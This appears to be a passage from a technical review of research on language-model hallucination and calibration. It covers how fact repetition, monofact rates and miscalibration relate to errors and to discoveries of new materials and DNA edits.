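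Private fine-tuning also made GPT-J spread its next-token probabilities over more tokens, as the noise did in the word-pair model. But nobody knows p for Wikipedia, so these experiments do not measure miscalibration. The private models may simply have failed to learn the facts. In another test, GPT-2 learned invented facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. At privacy budgets of 13 or less, it learned none, even when it saw them 60 times per pass. The model can therefore fail to learn facts that are in its training data, so the monofact rate underestimates how much it is missing.

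### From small models to large ones

Much larger models also appear to make fewer errors about common facts than about rare ones. Kalai and colleagues observe that large language models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked state-of-the-art models who wrote various academic papers, and used citation counts to estimate how often text mentions each paper. Across models and disciplines, the models invented authors less often for papers with more citations. Citation counts also correlated with search results and with how often the titles appear in a large text collection. These correlations, which come from prompted answers, support a link between frequency and error but do not show that causing miscalibration would reduce errors.

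The evidence from language models for that claim is limited to four small models. The 40 percent reduction came from T5, whose design is unlike that of most current chatbots. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to theirs, the best result was a reduction of 8 to 10 percent, and repetition at the wrong time made hallucination worse.

Repetition may also do more harm in larger models. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, repeated documents made up 10 percent of the training tokens, but the number of repeats varied. A moderate number of repeats did the most harm. At worst, the smallest model did only as well on new text as one trained without repetition using 81 percent of the computing power. For the largest model, the figure was 67 percent.

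The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest. If this trend continued, ten repeats, as in the T5 experiment, would be the worst choice for a model with around 6 billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend for exact predictions in very large models. They also measured loss on new text, not hallucination, and a model can have a higher loss and still make fewer false statements. Their results therefore do not contradict Miao and Kearns's, but they suggest that getting the same benefit in a large model could greatly increase its loss on new text.

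Miao and Kearns acknowledge other possible drawbacks of repeating facts. A model may bring up the repeated facts too often, which they compare to a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one of its internal features. Repetition could also interfere with learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic, that let a model make correct new statements. Film facts and invented biographies contain no such rules, so discouraging new statements in these experiments removes almost no true ones.

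## Calibration and the discovery of new materials and DNA edits

Discouraging a model from writing anything new could be a serious drawback in science, where a chemist may want it to propose compounds that nobody has listed. Uzunoglu and colleagues apply Kalai and Vempala's definition of calibration to discoveries, meaning true statements absent from the training data. Monofacts raise the bounds on discovery as well as the lower bound on hallucination described earlier.

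### Why the original assumptions leave almost no room

Given the training data, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is

the sum over unseen statements y of g(y) × the chance that y is true.

Kalai and Vempala proved that this sum is tiny, at most one in a million in the earlier example, by assuming that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A million of the model's new statements would therefore contain at most one discovery on average. Uzunoglu and colleagues are interested in the sum itself, but these assumptions already fix it near zero.

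Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts and excludes those that follow from rules. Scientific discoveries fit neither description well. For example, known compounds make some new formulas more plausible than others but don't determine which ones correspond to real compounds.

### A band of plausible candidates

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups. The candidates are statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Each has a probability of being true between α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1. All other unseen statements form an arbitrary band, to which the original assumptions still apply.

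Among the candidates a model generates, the expected ratio of true statements to false ones then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the model makes between one and nine false statements for each discovery. Nearly certain candidates give a better ratio, but they are closer to what people already know.

A model can also write arbitrary falsehoods instead of candidates. Its leakage, ρ, is the share of its unseen output made up of these falsehoods. Calibration does not keep ρ low. Kalai and Vempala's nearly calibrated model spreads its unseen probability evenly, so with a thousand candidates and a billion arbitrary statements, ρ would be about 0.999999 and the model would discover almost nothing.

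### An upper and a lower bound

The upper bound starts from the fact that at most a share β of the candidates a model generates will be true, on average. If the model is calibrated, it gives the candidates no more probability than the missing mass. Miscalibration can add to this, so with probability at least 1 − γ,

expected discovery rate ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/γ)/n)).

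For the lower bound, the model must give unseen statements at least roughly the missing mass less its miscalibration. A share 1 − ρ of this goes to candidates, and at least a share α of those are true:

expected discovery rate ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)).

The last bracket is the original lower bound on hallucination, except that R now compares true statements only with the arbitrary band. Miscalibration, defined as before, raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound.

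Take α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, with a million training examples, one true statement per million arbitrary ones and 99 percent confidence:

| Monofact rate | Miscalibration | Lower bound on discovery | Upper bound on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.5% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5% | 30.2% |

Doubling the monofact rate roughly doubles both bounds if the model stays calibrated. But the ranges before and after the doubling overlap, so the discovery rate could fall from 8 to 4 percent without violating either theorem. If miscalibration rises along with the monofact rate, as it does between the first and last rows, the lower bound does not change.

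Nobody knows α or β for a real science, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that both parameters are hard to estimate, so experiments can check the direction of the trend but not the predicted numbers.

### Groups that mix candidates with known facts

Both theorems also require that no group contain both a candidate and a statement from the training data. Without this condition, averaging can move probability from known facts to candidates.

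Suppose the training data contain eight facts, each with a frequency of 0.1 in real text. There are also 32 candidates. Half of them are true, with a frequency of 0.0125 each, so the missing mass is 0.2. Nothing indicates which half, so α and β are both one half. Two models are perfectly calibrated here:

| Groups | Probability of each known fact | Probability of each candidate | Share of output that is discoveries |
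|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts and candidates separate | 0.1 | 0.00625 | 10% |
| All 40 statements together | 0.025 | 0.025 | 40% |

If we use the missing mass itself and ignore sampling error, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. The first model's discovery rate equals this bound. The second model, the uniform distribution, makes discoveries at four times that rate, but false statements also make up 40 percent of its output, compared with 10 percent for the first model.

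Averaging can also move probability the other way, from a frequent but unseen truth to rarer facts in the same group. Regularity kept this effect small in the original theorem. But here the data are evidence for the candidates, so the lower bound needs the condition too.

The groups determine how demanding the condition is. A model that gives every output a different probability meets it automatically, but its miscalibration is then its full distance from p. Wider groups make mixing likely, since a plausible new compound and a rare known one may well have similar probabilities. The experiments don't measure the groups or whether they mix.

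### The two tasks

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In the first, the model receives a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and has to give the exact formula. The training examples come from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database of materials. The test uses formulas that first appear in the September 2025 version.

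The second task uses data from *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* (Gosai, Castro and colleagues, 2024), which measured how strongly 200-base pieces of DNA switch on a gene in three human cell lines, derived from blood, liver and nerve tumours. The model receives one of these sequences and the desired change in activity in each cell line, and has to find the single edit recorded in the data. There are 600 possible single-base replacements, and insertions add more. The test examples are a random held-out part of the data rather than later additions.

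For each task, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. They first trained models to answer directly, using 10,000 materials examples or 20,000 DNA examples, and then trained them on 4,000 more examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. Each stage was one pass over the data.

These experiments define "monofact" more loosely than the theorems do. For materials, it is a set of elements that occurs in only one training example, even though the answer is a formula. For DNA, it is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The monofact rates also result from deliberate selection, while the test set stays the same, so they do not estimate the missing mass of the test distribution as the rate in a random sample would.

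### More monofacts, more discoveries

Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models, after both stages, and with either one attempt or sixteen. The table gives the percentage of test materials for which gpt-oss-20b found the right formula at least once in sixteen attempts.

| Input | Monofact rate 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
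| Without it | 13.9 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

Having the structure makes the task easier than a real search, where nobody knows the material's structure. But the gain from monofacts is about the same without the structure. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range. With the structure, the gain in the lower half is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about one point.

The discovery rate in the theorems is the chance that a single sampled statement is a discovery, and these percentages do not measure it. If all prompts were equally hard, a 2 percent chance per attempt would lead to success on about 28 percent of prompts within sixteen attempts. For the single attempt, the model always chose the most likely next token, so its output was not a sample from g.

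Training sets with more monofacts usually contain more kinds of material, so variety could have explained the result. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements. At a monofact rate of zero, each combination appears twice. At a rate of 40 percent, 4,000 combinations appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. Discovery still rose with the monofact rate. Giving the model more time to reason increased discovery but did not remove the trend.

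Monofacts from the other field helped less reliably. When models trained on DNA examples plus a fixed set of materials data, more DNA monofacts generally led to more new materials, though not at every step. Models trained on DNA alone found far fewer materials and showed no such trend.

### Whether the materials were new

A material that first appears in the later database is not necessarily a recent discovery. According to the Materials Project's change log, *Database Versions*, most additions between the two versions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. One of the log's two counts is misprinted, but Ballmer's forum thread, *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, gives a total of 45,608 GNoME materials.

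In November 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues announced GNoME's predictions of 381,000 new stable crystals in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Both language models have knowledge cutoffs in mid-2024, so their training data could have included some of the test formulas. A "true" formula here is usually one that a calculation supports, not one that somebody has made in a laboratory. Merchant and colleagues could match only 736 of their structures to crystals that experimenters had made independently.

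Any earlier exposure to the test materials would weaken the claim of "discovery" more than the trend. The exposure was the same at every monofact rate, so it cannot easily explain why the rate mattered. Before training, both models predicted the structure files of test materials less well than those of training materials, which is some evidence that they had not memorised the test files.

A larger difficulty is linking the trend to the theorems. In the theory, monofacts allow more discovery because a calibrated model puts more probability on unseen statements. This happened on held-out materials from the November 2024 version, where gpt-oss-20b produced more new formulas, both true and false, as the monofact rate rose. On the later materials, however, 98 to 99 percent of its output was unseen at every monofact rate, and discovery rose because more of that unseen output was correct.

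The theorems do not predict this improvement. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in distribution. By one measure, the mix of elements in the later materials differs from that of the training data almost 13 times as much as the mix in the held-out materials does. The main materials result is therefore a separate finding, and the held-out materials are the better test of the theory.

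### Repeated training and the calibration error

To test the effect of miscalibration, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the second-stage materials data for three or five epochs instead of one. This did not change the monofact rate, which they count before any repetition. After one epoch, the expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly the same at every monofact rate. After three or five epochs, the ECE rose with the monofact rate, and discovery no longer rose with it. The extra epochs improved discovery at low monofact rates, but a single epoch worked best at high ones.

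This fits the lower bound, which stops rising if miscalibration rises as fast as the monofact rate. It is not a strict prediction, because the upper bound then rises faster and would allow even more discoveries.

The appendix shows that the ECE in this experiment also differs from the miscalibration in the theorems. For each test prompt, Uzunoglu and colleagues took sixteen answers and used each formula's share of them as the model's confidence in that formula. They sorted these confidences into ten bins of equal width and, within each bin, compared them with how often the formulas were correct. This measures calibration by correctness, which may differ from calibration by frequency here because the prompts come from the later materials, which have a different distribution. The theorems also concern output without a prompt.

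Sixteen answers are also too few to measure small probabilities. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 formulas, one of which is correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each formula a probability of 0.1 percent and 0.1 percent of the formulas are correct. A formula that appears once in sixteen answers gets a confidence of 6.25 percent, so the measured error is about six percentage points. The effect is largest when the answers vary a lot. Given only the set of elements, gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 13.67 different formulas in sixteen answers at a monofact rate of 100 percent. It produced fewer different formulas with the full input, which the ECE measurement used, so the effect on that measurement should be smaller.

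The experiment shows that the benefit of monofacts can disappear while a related calibration error grows. It cannot show that miscalibration is the cause, because repeated training also encourages memorisation and may change which candidates the model favours. The DNA task has no calibration measurement. A direct test would need artificial data with a known p, as in Miao and Kearns's experiments, but with enough structure for some unseen statements to be plausible.
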